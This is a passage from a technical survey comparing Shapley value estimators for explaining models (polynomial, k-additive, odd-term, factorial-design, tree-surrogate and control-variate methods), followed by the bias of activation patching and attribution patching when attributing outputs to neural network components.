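In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli and colleagues reduce the residuals by fitting a polynomial. The user chooses a set of interactions, and the regression minimises

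Σ w(S) · [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ β_T ]²

where the inner sum covers all single features and chosen interactions T that lie entirely within S. The weights w(S) are those of KernelSHAP, and the coefficients must again add up to v(N) − v(∅). The estimate for feature i then splits each fitted term equally among its members:

φ̂ᵢ = Σ β_T / |T|, summed over all fitted terms T that contain i

One might expect this to be biased if the chosen terms are the wrong ones. To test this on the running example, suppose we include x1·x2 as the only interaction, although v contains no such pair term. Fitted to all coalitions, the polynomial is

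−x2 + 2·x3 + 6·x1·x2

This describes v badly because it has no separate effect for feature 1 and assigns the three-way interaction to a pair of features. Yet its Shapley values are the same as those of v: 0 + 3 = 3 for feature 1, −1 + 3 = 2 for feature 2, and 2 for feature 3.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this works for any choice of interactions. A least-squares fit finds the function closest to v within some family, and the Shapley values are the coefficients of the closest linear function. Because the polynomials include all the linear functions, finding the polynomial closest to v and then the linear function closest to that polynomial gives the same linear function as fitting v directly. In the same way, one can find the nearest point on a line by first finding the nearest point on a plane that contains the line. PolySHAP is therefore consistent whether or not v is a polynomial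 of the chosen form, and a bad choice of terms increases the variance but does not create an error floor.

The weighted sum of squared residuals falls as terms are added. In the running example it is 60 for the linear fit, 24 with the pair x1·x2 and 6 with all three pairs. But fitting more coefficients takes more data. The guarantee for Leverage SHAP also holds for polynomials, with the number of coefficients in place of n. According to this bound, extra terms help only if they reduce the squared residuals by a larger factor than they increase the number of coefficients.

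Pairing changes which polynomial terms are worth adding. Polynomials up to order 2 contain the same functions as Fourier terms up to order 2, so moving from a linear fit to a second-order one adds only even functions, which don't affect the odd fit in a paired sample. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired KernelSHAP and paired second-order PolySHAP therefore give exactly the same estimates, provided there are enough samples to fit the polynomial. With 60 features, the polynomial has 1,830 coefficients and KernelSHAP has 60, so pairing gives the benefit of all pair terms with a small fraction of the samples. Fumagalli and colleagues also conjectured that orders 3 and 4 agree, as do orders 5 and 6, and so on, which the later paper on the odd part proved.

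The experiments covered 15 value functions with 8 to 101 features, and 30 predictions for each. The models were random forests for tabular data and neural networks for images and film reviews. Without pairing, each additional order improved the estimates if the budget was large enough to fit it. With pairing, the curves for orders 1 and 2 coincided, and so did those for orders 3 and 4, so third-order terms were the first to make a difference. The table shows the mean squared error for four value functions with paired sampling.

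| Value function | Features | KernelSHAP | Third-order PolySHAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, random forest | 14 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 63-fold |
| Real-estate prices, random forest | 15 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,900-fold |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 14 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3-fold |
| Images, vision transformer | 9 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2-fold |

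Third-order terms remove nearly all the remaining error for the two forests but little of it for the two neural networks. This is consistent with the substantial weight such networks have at higher orders in their Fourier spectra. On the film reviews, fitting only half of the third-order terms gave a lower error (5.3 × 10⁻⁵) than fitting all of them, apparently because estimating the extra coefficients adds more error than the smaller residuals remove.

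The main limit of this approach is the number of coefficients it has to fit. A complete third-order polynomial for 60 features has 36,050 coefficients, but the largest budget in the experiments was 20,000 evaluations. For the models with 60 or more features, Fumagalli and colleagues could include only a few third-order terms, and the improvements were modest. Other estimators ranked the features clearly better than PolySHAP on these large models. The researchers suspect that features with small attributions cause most of the difference.

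### The k-additive version

*Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2026) proposes a closely related estimator, SVAkADD. A k-additive game has no interactions above order k, so the surrogate comes from the same family as a PolySHAP polynomial with all terms up to that order. The coefficients differ because SVAkADD writes the surrogate in terms of Shapley interaction indices, which extend the Shapley value to sets of features. The index of a single feature is its Shapley value, so the fit gives the Shapley value estimates directly.

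Pelegrina and colleagues proved that the fit to all coalitions gives the exact Shapley values for k = 1, 2 and 3, and conjectured the same for higher k. Fumagalli and colleagues proved it for every k, but still recommend PolySHAP, partly because SVAkADD estimates an additional constant. PolySHAP matches v at both the empty and the full coalition, whereas SVAkADD matches only the difference between those two values, so its fitted function can shift by a constant.

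Leaving the constant free can also help. In the running example, the linear Shapley fit is too high by 3 on average for the six coalitions between the empty and the full one. A constant of −3 corrects this completely and leaves residuals of 1 and −1, as pairing does, without halving the number of rows. With the seven added features, a constant can remove only the average of the even residual, which is −3 for some coalitions and 0 for others.

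Pelegrina and colleagues tested orders k = 1 to 4 on six data sets with 9 to 14 features. The tasks included explaining single predictions and measuring how much each feature adds to a model's accuracy, which required training a new random forest for every coalition. Orders 1 and 2 converged slowly, and orders 3 and 4 were much faster on most data sets. They prefer order 3 because it needs fewer evaluations to start. The odd-even split suggests another reason to stop at order 3, since order 4 adds only even terms, which contribute nothing directly to the Shapley values, though they can still absorb noise in an unpaired sample.

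With k = 3, SVAkADD converged faster than KernelSHAP on four of the six data sets. KernelSHAP did better on the other two, the Titanic and breast cancer data sets, until the budget was large.

To choose k, Pelegrina and colleagues suggest fitting several orders to the same sample and stopping where the fit to v no longer improves much. This rule can mislead when the samples are paired. For example, if the game is x1 + 6·x1·x2 with three features and the sample contains all six coalitions between the empty and the full one, going from k = 1 to k = 2 reduces SVAkADD's sum of squared residuals from 12 to zero, but its estimates are the exact (4, 3, 0) at both orders. Measuring the fit to the odd part of v would avoid this problem.

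### OddSHAP

Even a third-order polynomial is mostly superfluous if only a few of its terms are large. OddSHAP, the estimator in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, selects a limited number of odd terms of any order and leaves out the even ones. It works as follows:

1. Draw paired coalitions without replacement, with every coalition size equally likely, and evaluate v on them.
2. Fit an ensemble of decision trees to the results. By default it has 100 trees with a maximum depth of 10.
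3. Convert the trees into Fourier terms with the method from *ProxySPEX*, and keep the odd-order interactions with the largest weights. Including the n single features, the regression gets about m/10 terms.
4. Compute ½·[v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] for each pair, and fit the selected terms to these m/2 values with the Shapley weights. The constraint at the empty and full coalitions holds exactly.
5. Give each member of a fitted term T a share of −2·β_T/|T|, and add up the shares.

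With 101 features and 10,000 evaluations, this allows 899 interactions, compared with 166,650 possible triples. If the budget is below ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees.

The trees are used only to select which terms enter the regression. By the same argument as for PolySHAP, the regression gives the exact Shapley values once the sample covers all coalitions, as long as it includes all the single-feature terms. A poor selection therefore raises the variance but leaves no error once all coalitions are sampled. Small budgets may introduce some bias, because the same outputs are used to select the terms and to fit their coefficients.

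Fumagalli and colleagues tested how many terms to include by varying the number of evaluations per term while keeping the budget at 10,000. Without any interactions, OddSHAP is the same as Leverage SHAP. With about 1,000 terms, the default, its mean squared error was at least 6 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on every value function shown, and 62 times lower on the breast-cancer data. They moved the real-estate data to the appendix because the improvement there was so large.

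Adding still more terms made the estimates worse. The highest setting had two evaluations per term, or 5,000 coefficients for 5,000 pairs. A regression with as many coefficients as rows can fit the sample almost perfectly, including variation the chosen terms do not explain, so overfitting is expected there. Tree depth mattered less. Estimates were stable for maximum depths of 5 or more, while shallower trees missed important interactions.

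A second experiment compared paired and unpaired samples with the same number of evaluations. Pairing gave lower error on all data sets at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 evaluations, so the benefit of removing the even part exceeded the harm from losing half the rows in each of these models. The worst combination was an unpaired sample with only odd terms, because no term fits the even part of v and all of it becomes noise. With paired samples, including even terms was slightly worse than leaving them out, because they took up places that odd interactions could have used.

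Fumagalli and colleagues warn, however, that pairing is not guaranteed to be better, because it leaves fewer independent rows. This increases the variance and makes similar terms harder to tell apart. They also suggest that large even terms might help to find large odd ones, since Butler and colleagues had observed that even and odd interactions tend to be related in real models.

The regression also adds computing time, which grows with the cube of the budget m because the number of terms grows with the budget. Beyond 10,000 evaluations, the regression accounts for almost all of OddSHAP's own computing time. The OddSHAP paper suggests capping the number of terms at large budgets. The added time hardly matters if each evaluation of the model is slow.

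### Assuming that high orders are zero

PolySHAP and OddSHAP leave terms out of the fit, but random sampling turns the omitted terms into noise that averages out. If an estimator uses a fixed set of coalitions, the omitted terms cause bias. In the running example, if we assume that v has no interactions above order 2 and always evaluate the pairs {1}, {2, 3} and {2}, {1, 3}, the result is always (4, 3, 0). The variance is zero, the bias is (1, 1, −2), and the total squared error is 6. Choosing two of the three pairs at random also gives an expected squared error of 6, all of it from variance.

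Researchers have long used fixed sets of this kind in the design of experiments. A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors, while a fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset. As *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains, the subset requires fewer runs but makes it impossible to estimate some higher-order interactions. Experimenters traditionally use their knowledge of the subject to decide which interactions they can ignore, but someone explaining a black-box model often has no such knowledge.

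Zhou, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Fast approximation of Shapley values through fractional factorial designs*, apply the idea to Shapley values. Their method needs a number of evaluations that grows with n², and they report significantly more accurate results than several popular methods for the same amount of computation. The method treats all interactions of order 5 and above as zero. Since even orders cancel, the design only has to separate the Fourier terms of orders 1 and 3.

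Whether this truncation does any harm depends on the model. Fumagalli and colleagues compared the fixed design with OddSHAP at similar budgets. The tree ensembles in their benchmark had almost no weight beyond order 5, and the fixed design did very well on them. On the breast-cancer data, OddSHAP's mean squared error was nearly 7 times as high as the fixed design's. The fixed design was also more accurate on two synthetic data sets with 60 features, and the methods were about equally accurate on two larger tabular data sets. The results for real-estate prices are ambiguous, because Fumagalli and colleagues describe the fixed design as more accurate but report lower average errors for OddSHAP.

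The truncation failed on the neural networks. The fixed design's mean squared error was 2.6 times that of ordinary permutation sampling on DistilBERT and 4.4 times on a vision transformer with 16 patches, although permutation sampling makes no assumption about interactions. Repeating the same design would not help, since the bias from the omitted orders is the same in every run. Randomly assigning features to positions in the design would turn part of this bias into variance, which averaging several runs would reduce.

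Zhou and colleagues correct for the bias by estimating it from additional random samples. In tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, this correction reduced the error on the vision transformer about eightfold but made the estimates worse on almost every other task. The extra sampling adds noise, which outweighs the benefit on tree ensembles because there was little bias to remove. That does not explain the result for DistilBERT, where the uncorrected error was large and the correction did not lower it.

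## Can a tree surrogate cut the variance without adding bias?

A polynomial surrogate needs a coefficient for every interaction it might contain, which rules out complete third-order fits for models with many features. An ensemble of decision trees avoids this problem because the fitting procedure picks which features each tree combines. Software can also compute the ensemble's Shapley values exactly. These are biased if the ensemble doesn't match v, but a sample of coalitions can correct them.

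### How trees represent interactions

A tree surrogate for v takes the indicators x1, …, xₙ as its inputs, and each split separates the coalitions with a feature from those without it. For the running example, v = x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3, a tree with four leaves is exact:

| Leaf | Output |
|---|---|
| without feature 1 | 0 |
| with 1, without 2 | 1 |
| with 1 and 2, without 3 | 1 |
| with 1, 2 and 3 | 7 |

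The usual fitting procedure is greedy: it makes the split that most reduces the squared error, then repeats this within each part. If all eight coalitions count equally, the average output is 2.5 higher with feature 1 than without it. The difference is only 1.5 for feature 2 and for feature 3, so the first split is on feature 1. Among the coalitions with feature 1, adding feature 2 raises the average output from 1 to 4, so the next split is on feature 2. Three splits are enough to capture the interaction, and the procedure doesn't have to search through triples of features.

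This works only if part of the interaction also appears in lower-order effects. If v is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise, neither feature changes the average output by itself, so a greedy procedure gets no immediate improvement in fit from splitting on either.

Butler and colleagues found that such cases are uncommon in two of their tasks, film reviews and image captioning. They recovered the largest Fourier terms of v for 20 inputs, removed one feature at a time from each term, and found that the smaller set was also among the largest terms in more than 80% of cases on average. Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier expansion itself, because an interaction that requires all its features to be present has equally large terms for every subset of them.

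Boosting fits the trees one after another, each to the residuals of the sum so far, so separate interactions can go into separate trees. In a random forest, every tree has to fit the whole function. If a function has ten three-way interactions that share no features, a boosted ensemble can represent it exactly with ten trees of four leaves each, while a single tree would need 4¹⁰ leaves, or about a million. In tests by Butler and colleagues, boosted trees also predicted better than random forests, both on an artificial function and on film reviews. ProxySPEX, which uses boosted trees, matched the prediction accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations.

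### Shapley values from the leaves

Each leaf of a tree is active for coalitions that contain r particular features and lack ℓ others. If we add features in a random order, the leaf switches on when the last of the r required features arrives, provided that none of the ℓ excluded features has come earlier. It switches off when the first excluded feature arrives. A leaf with output c therefore contributes

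- c · (r − 1)! · ℓ! / (r + ℓ)! to each required feature
- −c · r! · (ℓ − 1)! / (r + ℓ)! to each excluded feature

and nothing to the rest. In the running example, feature 1 gets 1/2 from the second leaf, 1/6 from the third and 7/3 from the fourth, which add up to its Shapley value of 3.

Shapley values are linear, so an ensemble's Shapley values are the sums of the values for each leaf of each tree. Witter and colleagues give a version of this calculation for any attribution that weights marginal contributions by coalition size, including the Banzhaf value.

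ProxySPEX uses a slower method, converting the trees into Fourier terms. A tree of depth 6 has up to 64 leaves, and each leaf expands into up to 64 terms. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extended the leaf calculation to interactions. On nine data sets, the extended calculation was usually from 2 to more than 10,000 times as fast as the Fourier conversion. The conversion was slightly faster only for third-order interactions in some very shallow trees.

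### The bias of an uncorrected surrogate

The attributions from ProxySPEX describe the surrogate, and nothing in the method corrects for its difference from v. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw coalitions uniformly and evaluate v on them.
2. Fit boosted trees, choosing their settings by cross-validation.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier terms and keep the largest.
4. Optionally, refit the coefficients of these terms by regression on the same sample.

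Butler and colleagues found that about 200 terms predicted the outputs as well as the full ensemble. But small terms that hardly matter for predicting v can matter a lot for Shapley values. Suppose one feature adds 1 to the output on its own, and ten others add another 1 only when they are all present. The first feature's Shapley value is 1, and each of the others has a value of 0.1. If coalitions are drawn uniformly, all ten are present in only one of every 1,024, so their interaction accounts for about 0.4% of the variance of v.

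In the implementation that Thies and colleagues describe, ProxySPEX keeps the smallest set of terms with at least 95% of the squared weight. Here, that leaves only the constant and the first feature's own term. The ten other features get zero, and half of the output is missing from the attributions, whatever the budget.

A surrogate can also have an error floor without this truncation. A sum of depth-2 trees contains no interactions above order 2, however many trees we add. If we fit such a sum to the running example with equal weight on all eight coalitions, the best fit accounts for 89% of the variance of v. Its Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5 instead of 3, 2 and 2.

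Regularisation has a similar effect at small budgets. XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, computes a leaf's prediction by dividing the sum of the residuals by their number plus a penalty, which is 1 by default. If the sample contains the full coalition three times, a leaf for the interaction gets 18/4 = 4.5 instead of 6. Without further trees, the surrogate is

f = x1 + 4.5·x1·x2·x3

and its Shapley values are again 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5. More trees or more samples would reduce this error, but they would not help with interactions that the trees are too shallow to contain.

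### Sampling the residual

Because Shapley values are linear in the value function,

φ(v) = φ(f) + φ(v − f)

for any surrogate f. The leaves give φ(f) exactly, so only φ(v − f), the Shapley values of the residual, requires sampling. Evaluating f costs almost nothing, so one evaluation of v also gives the residual for that coalition.

With the surrogate above, the residual is 1.5·x1·x2·x3. In a random order of the features, feature 1 is credited with 1.5 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. Its corrected estimate is 4 with probability 1/3 and 2.5 with probability 2/3, which averages to the exact value of 3. The variance is 1.5² · (1/3) · (2/3) = 0.5 per order, compared with 8 when permutation sampling estimates v directly.

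For a surrogate that was fitted beforehand, the expected squared errors, summed over the three features, are:

| Orders sampled | Surrogate alone | Permutation sampling | Surrogate with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.015 |

With a single order, the correction increases the error because it replaces a small bias with a larger variance. With three or more orders, the corrected estimate is the most accurate.

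A bad surrogate doesn't bias the corrected estimate, but it can increase the variance. If the surrogate's coefficient for the interaction were 15, the residual would be −9·x1·x2·x3, and feature 1's variance would be 18 per order. Sampling without a surrogate would then be more accurate.

### Control variates

Statisticians call this technique a control variate, and Goldwasser and Hooker applied it to attributions in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*. They use the same sampled coalitions to estimate the Shapley values of both the model and a surrogate whose exact values are known. The corrected estimate is

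φ̂(v) − c · [φ̂(f) − φ(f)]

With c = 1, this is the surrogate's exact value plus a sampled estimate for the residual. The best c is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the surrogate's estimate. With that c, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the original, where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates.

In the running example, the estimates for v and f are perfectly correlated, since both depend only on whether feature 1 arrives last. With c = 6/4.5 = 4/3, every order gives exactly 3. A surrogate therefore only has to match the shape of the interactions, because c can correct their size. In practice, c comes from the same sample as the estimates, which can introduce a small bias.

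Goldwasser and Hooker build the surrogate from the model's derivatives instead of sampled outputs. They use a second-order Taylor expansion around the input for marginal removal. For conditional removal, they treat the features as jointly normal and use a first-order expansion. For random forests, which have no useful derivatives, they measure how much the output changes over large steps in each feature.

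The tests covered five data sets, with 40 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. The table shows how much the control variate reduced KernelSHAP's variance. Each reduction is the median over the five features with the highest Shapley values, averaged over the inputs.

| Model and removal | Simulated | Bank | Breast cancer | Census | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, marginal | 24% | 84% | 87% | 3% | 94% |
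| Logistic regression, conditional | 51% | 69% | 94% | 59% | 87% |
| Neural network, marginal | 22% | 25% | 86% | −1% | 80% |
| Neural network, conditional | 51% | 40% | 92% | 51% | 87% |
| Random forest, marginal | 37% | 4% | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Random forest, conditional | 54% | 1% | 17% | 3% | 22% |

A 94% reduction has the same effect as drawing about 17 times as many samples, while a 14% reduction has the same effect as drawing only 1.16 times as many. The gains are smallest for random forests on real data, where a smooth expansion fits a step function poorly.

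For neural networks, the method worked better with conditional removal. Goldwasser and Hooker suspect that steep derivatives make the second-order expansion unreliable. Conditional removal may also help because correlated features then create interactions in v, and a linear surrogate with the same assumed distribution reproduces some of them.

Goldwasser and Hooker suggest combining their method with other variance-reduction methods, including paired sampling. With marginal removal, however, a second-order expansion has no interactions above order 2, so paired sampling already estimates the expansion's Shapley values without error. The bracket in the formula is then always zero, so the control variate changes nothing. To reduce the variance of paired sampling, a surrogate has to capture interactions of order 3 or higher, as tree ensembles can.

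### Regression MSR and cross-fitting

Regression MSR, the method of Witter and colleagues, combines a fitted surrogate with maximum sample reuse. Because it applies the MSR weights to the residuals, its variance depends on the squares of v(S) − f(S) instead of the squares of v(S). In the revised version of their paper, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw m coalitions, evaluate v on them, and divide them into K groups.
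2. For each group, fit a surrogate to the coalitions in all the other groups.
3. Compute the surrogate's exact Shapley values.
4. Use MSR on the held-out group to estimate the Shapley values of the residual, and add them.
5. Average the K results.

Fitting the surrogate and correcting it on separate coalitions is called cross-fitting. It makes the estimator unbiased because each surrogate is fixed before we look at the held-out group, and the linearity argument holds for any fixed surrogate.

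One could instead fit a single surrogate to all m sampled coalitions and use the same coalitions to correct it. The resulting estimator is still consistent, because a correction that covers every possible coalition is exact for any surrogate. But it is biased at smaller budgets, because fitting makes the residuals smaller on the sampled coalitions than on the rest. If the trees reproduce every sampled output, the correction is zero, however wrong they are about the remaining coalitions.

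To see the difference in the running example, suppose that every coalition size is equally likely, so a quarter of the draws are the full coalition. The surrogate equals v if its training sample contains the full coalition, and x1 otherwise. With four draws, the estimates for feature 1 are:

| Draws of the full coalition | Probability | Same sample for both | Cross-fitting with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
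| none | 32% | 1 | 1 |
| one, or one in each group and possibly more | see below | 3 | 4 or 3 |

| – exactly one | 42% | 3 | 4 |
| – at least one in each group | 19% | 3 | 3 |
| two in one group, none in the other | 7% | 3 | 6 |
| average estimate | | 2.37 | 3 |

Using the same sample for both steps gives a bias of −0.63, which cross-fitting removes. But cross-fitting raises the expected squared error from 1.27 to 2.32, because it overcorrects when the full coalition is held out. The example favours the shared sample because the surrogate is perfect once its training data include the full coalition. Real trees also make errors on coalitions missing from their training data, and a shared sample hides those errors.

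When coalitions are sampled without replacement, the surrogate has never seen a held-out coalition, so that coalition's residual tends to be larger than average. Treating these residuals as typical of all coalitions would bias the estimate. Witter and colleagues therefore count the residuals of the training coalitions exactly and use the held-out residuals to represent only the coalitions outside the training sample.

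They also prove an error bound for independent draws. If m is at least K²n/(εδ), then with probability 1 − δ the squared error is at most ε times a weighted sum of the squared residuals of the worst of the K surrogates. The guarantee for Leverage SHAP has a similar form but uses the residuals of the best linear fit, which never shrink. The residuals of a tree surrogate can shrink as the training sample grows, and the error then falls faster than 1/m. The bound is weak for the ten groups that Witter and colleagues use, because the factor K² means that ten groups require 25 times as many draws as two.

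For a linear surrogate and Shapley values, the version without cross-fitting is exactly Leverage SHAP. MSR multiplies each residual by a factor proportional to xᵢ − s/n, where s is the coalition size. A least-squares fit under the Shapley constraint makes the weighted sum of these products zero for every feature, so the correction vanishes. A tree fit doesn't generally make this sum zero, but the resulting correction is still too small.

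Witter and colleagues compared the two versions on 112 combinations of data sets and attribution weightings, with 40 evaluations per feature. Cross-fitting was more accurate in 53 of the 112 comparisons for linear surrogates and in 90 for trees. With trees, the median error of the version without cross-fitting was 1.8 times as high. For Shapley values, the mean relative squared errors were:

| Surrogate and number of features | Same sample for both | Cross-fitting | Runtime with cross-fitting |
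|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, below 30 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 times as long |
| Linear, 30 or more | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 times as long |
| Trees, below 30 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 times as long |
| Trees, 30 or more | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 times as long |

Cross-fitting needs no additional evaluations of v, but it fits ten surrogates instead of one. Across all weightings, it therefore took 1.1 to 5.8 times as long for linear surrogates and 2.6 to 9.9 times as long for trees. Witter and colleagues recommend the shared sample when runtime is the main concern and cross-fitting otherwise.

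For linear surrogates, cross-fitting removes the bias without the large increase in variance that unbiased KernelSHAP causes. Its average error was only 17% higher than that of Leverage SHAP.

### When the correction hurts

ProxySHAP, the estimator of Thies and colleagues, applies the same decomposition to interaction indices for sets of features, such as the Shapley interaction indices in SVAkADD. The Shapley index of a pair i, j averages

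v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over coalitions S of the other features. In the running example, this is 0 if S is empty and 6 if S contains the third feature, so each pair has an index of 3. ProxySHAP fits XGBoost to the sampled coalitions, computes the exact indices of the trees, and optionally adds an MSR correction from the same sample.

Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of this correction can grow quickly with the order k of the index. If every coalition size is equally likely, the variance of MSR is at most proportional to

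- log n / m for single features
- nᵏ⁻¹ / m for sets of k ≥ 2 features

times the square of the largest absolute value of the function it is applied to. They also prove matching lower bounds.

The growth comes from coalitions that are rare in the sample but important for the index. With 60 features, the coalition containing only a given pair has a weight of 1/59 in that pair's index, but each draw has only a 1/107,970 chance of selecting it. A sample of 10,000 coalitions therefore has only a 9% chance of including it. To compensate, MSR multiplies the coalition's residual by 1,830 whenever it appears. The factor is 61 for a single feature and about 36,000 for a set of three.

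Drawing coalitions in proportion to their weights in the index would avoid this growth and keep the variance at most proportional to 4ᵏ/m, regardless of n. But the best distribution is different for each set of features, so a sample drawn for one interaction would give poor estimates of the others.

The theorem treats the residual as fixed, whereas ProxySHAP fits and corrects the surrogate on the same coalitions. Thies and colleagues therefore also tested the correction on 32 tabular data sets from the TabArena benchmark, explaining 30 predictions on each. They compared the squared error with and without the correction:

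- For the Shapley values of single features, the correction reliably improved the estimates.
- For pairs, it helped on data sets with up to 90 features if the budget was large enough, but the benefit shrank as the number of features grew.
- For sets of three, it made the estimates worse on data sets with more than 30 features, even at large budgets.

As a rule of thumb, they recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features. For larger models, they recommend it only if m is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, which in their experiments meant more than 10,000 evaluations for medium-sized games. The same limit of 30 features applies to Banzhaf interactions, where the correction for pairs stopped helping at about 35 features with a budget of 35,000 evaluations.

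The limit may partly reflect the choice of models. Thies and colleagues explained TabPFN, a neural network, on data sets with up to 25 features, and boosted trees on the larger ones. A tree surrogate probably fits another tree ensemble well, which leaves less bias for the correction to remove. A neural network with 60 features could benefit more from the correction than these results suggest. However, the correction also failed to improve explanations of CLIP, a neural network that matches images with text, in games with about 60 to 72 features, and it made the computation take about ten times as long.

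Thies and colleagues also tried fitting the surrogate on one part of the sample and correcting it on another, and the estimates became worse. This does not necessarily contradict the advantage of cross-fitting for trees, because the two experiments differ. A single split leaves fewer coalitions for both steps, whereas cross-fitting with ten groups trains each surrogate on 90% of the sample and still uses every coalition once for the correction. The split experiment also concerned interactions, where the correction is already noisier.

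When the correction is too noisy, the only way left to reduce the bias is to improve the surrogate. Thies and colleagues found that shallow trees worked best at small budgets and deeper trees at large budgets, where the sample contains enough information about high-order interactions. For data sets with more than 1,000 features, 2,000 trees of depth 3 were much more accurate than XGBoost's default of 100 trees of depth 6.

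## What bias do interactions cause when attributing to parts of a network?

The estimators discussed so far estimate averages over many coalitions. Researchers who want to know which parts, or components, of a neural network produce an output usually ask a simpler question, which is how much the output changes if they alter one component and leave the others alone. A component may be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. An estimate of one component's effect may include its interactions with others, although the exact effect does not.

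### Measuring one component at a time

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. It uses two prompts, such as a question about which country Barcelona is in and the same question about Beijing. We run the model on the first prompt, replace one component's activation with its activation on the second prompt, and let the later layers recompute. The effect is the resulting change in a metric, such as the log probability of "Spain".

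A coalition S here is the set of components we patch, not the set we keep, and v(S) is the resulting change in the metric. Patching component i alone has effect v({i}), which is the coefficient of its own term in the Möbius expansion. In the running example, v = x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3, the three individual effects are 1, 0 and 0, while the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 2.

We could also start from the second prompt and restore one component at a time. Restoring component 1 lowers v from 7 to 0, and restoring either of the others lowers it from 7 to 1. Without interactions, each component's effect would be the same size in both directions.

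Single effects also don't predict what happens when we patch several components together. In the example, they add up to 1, but patching all three components changes the metric by 7. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that nearly every study uses single-component scores to choose sets of components. It proves that the effect of a joint patch is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every pair and larger subset of the patched components.

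For N components, activation patching takes N evaluations per prompt pair, plus one for the unpatched model. This is far fewer than the 2ᴺ needed for exact Shapley values, but N can be enormous. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron separately at every token, which gives 2.7 billion neurons for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

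### Patching random sets of components

Kramár and colleagues tested an estimator called subsampling, which uses every evaluation to estimate all N effects. It makes m random draws, patching each component independently with probability p and recording the change in the metric. The estimate for component i is the average change in the draws that patch i minus the average change in the draws that don't. With p = 1/2, this is the simplest form of maximum sample reuse.

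To find the bias, suppose that v contains an effect cᵢ for each component and an interaction σᵢⱼ for each pair, but nothing of higher order. Every other component has the same probability p of being in a draw, whether or not the draw includes i. The effects of the other components, and the interactions among them, therefore cancel on average. Only cᵢ and the interactions of i remain, and each of these interactions is active with probability p:

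E[estimate] = cᵢ + p · Σ σᵢⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

Without interactions, the estimator is unbiased at every p. Otherwise its bias is p times the sum of the component's interactions, and drawing more sets does not reduce it.

An interaction of order k adds its size times pᵏ⁻¹ to the expected estimate for each component in it. In the running example, the expected estimate for component 1 is 1 + 6p², compared with a single effect of 1. This is 1.06 at p = 0.1 and 2.5 at p = 0.5, where it equals the Banzhaf value.

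The bias can be large even when p is small, because the sum may cover many components. If component i interacts with 10,000 others and each interaction has a size of 0.01, the bias at p = 0.01 is 1. If the interactions are negative, this bias can make a component with an effect of 1 appear to have none. Kramár and colleagues also use subsampling to bound the effects of components that a faster method may have missed, but their confidence bound accounts for sampling noise and not for this bias.

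Lowering p reduces the bias but can raise the variance, because only about pm of the m draws include component i. If the other components have fixed effects and no interactions, they add Σ cⱼ²/m to the variance at any p, because lowering p also means that each draw patches fewer of them. But researchers often average over many prompt pairs, and component i's own effect may vary between them. If the variance of that effect is τ², it adds τ²/(pm), which grows as p falls.

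The table shows the trade-off for component 1 of the running example, assuming that its own effect has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 across prompt pairs. The last two columns give the approximate root mean square error.

| p | Expected estimate | Error after 1,000 draws | Error after 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0006 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

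Of these values, 0.1 is best for the smaller budget and 0.01 for the larger one. Kramár and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.03 after noticing early on that larger values did consistently worse. They did not try smaller values.

Other researchers have preferred a large p. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removes 75% of a model's attention heads at once, because removing heads one at a time had revealed no specialised head that carries the information alone. This is meant to mitigate interactions between heads and measure each head's contribution more effectively. The researchers tested ratios from 12.5% to 87.5%, and with those above 50% they found smaller sets of heads that reproduced the model's behaviour equally well.

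### Estimating all effects from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a fast substitute for activation patching, replaces the patches with a linear approximation. Let M be the metric, a the activation of a component on the first prompt, and δ the change in this activation that a patch would make. The estimate is

∇M(a) · δ

where ∇M(a) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for all components.

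For a given prompt pair, nothing in this calculation is random. The sampling variance is zero, and the whole error is bias. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write it as

½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the component's activation. The first term measures the curvature of the metric along the patch. Repeating the calculation gives the same error, and averaging over prompt pairs removes only the part that changes sign between them.

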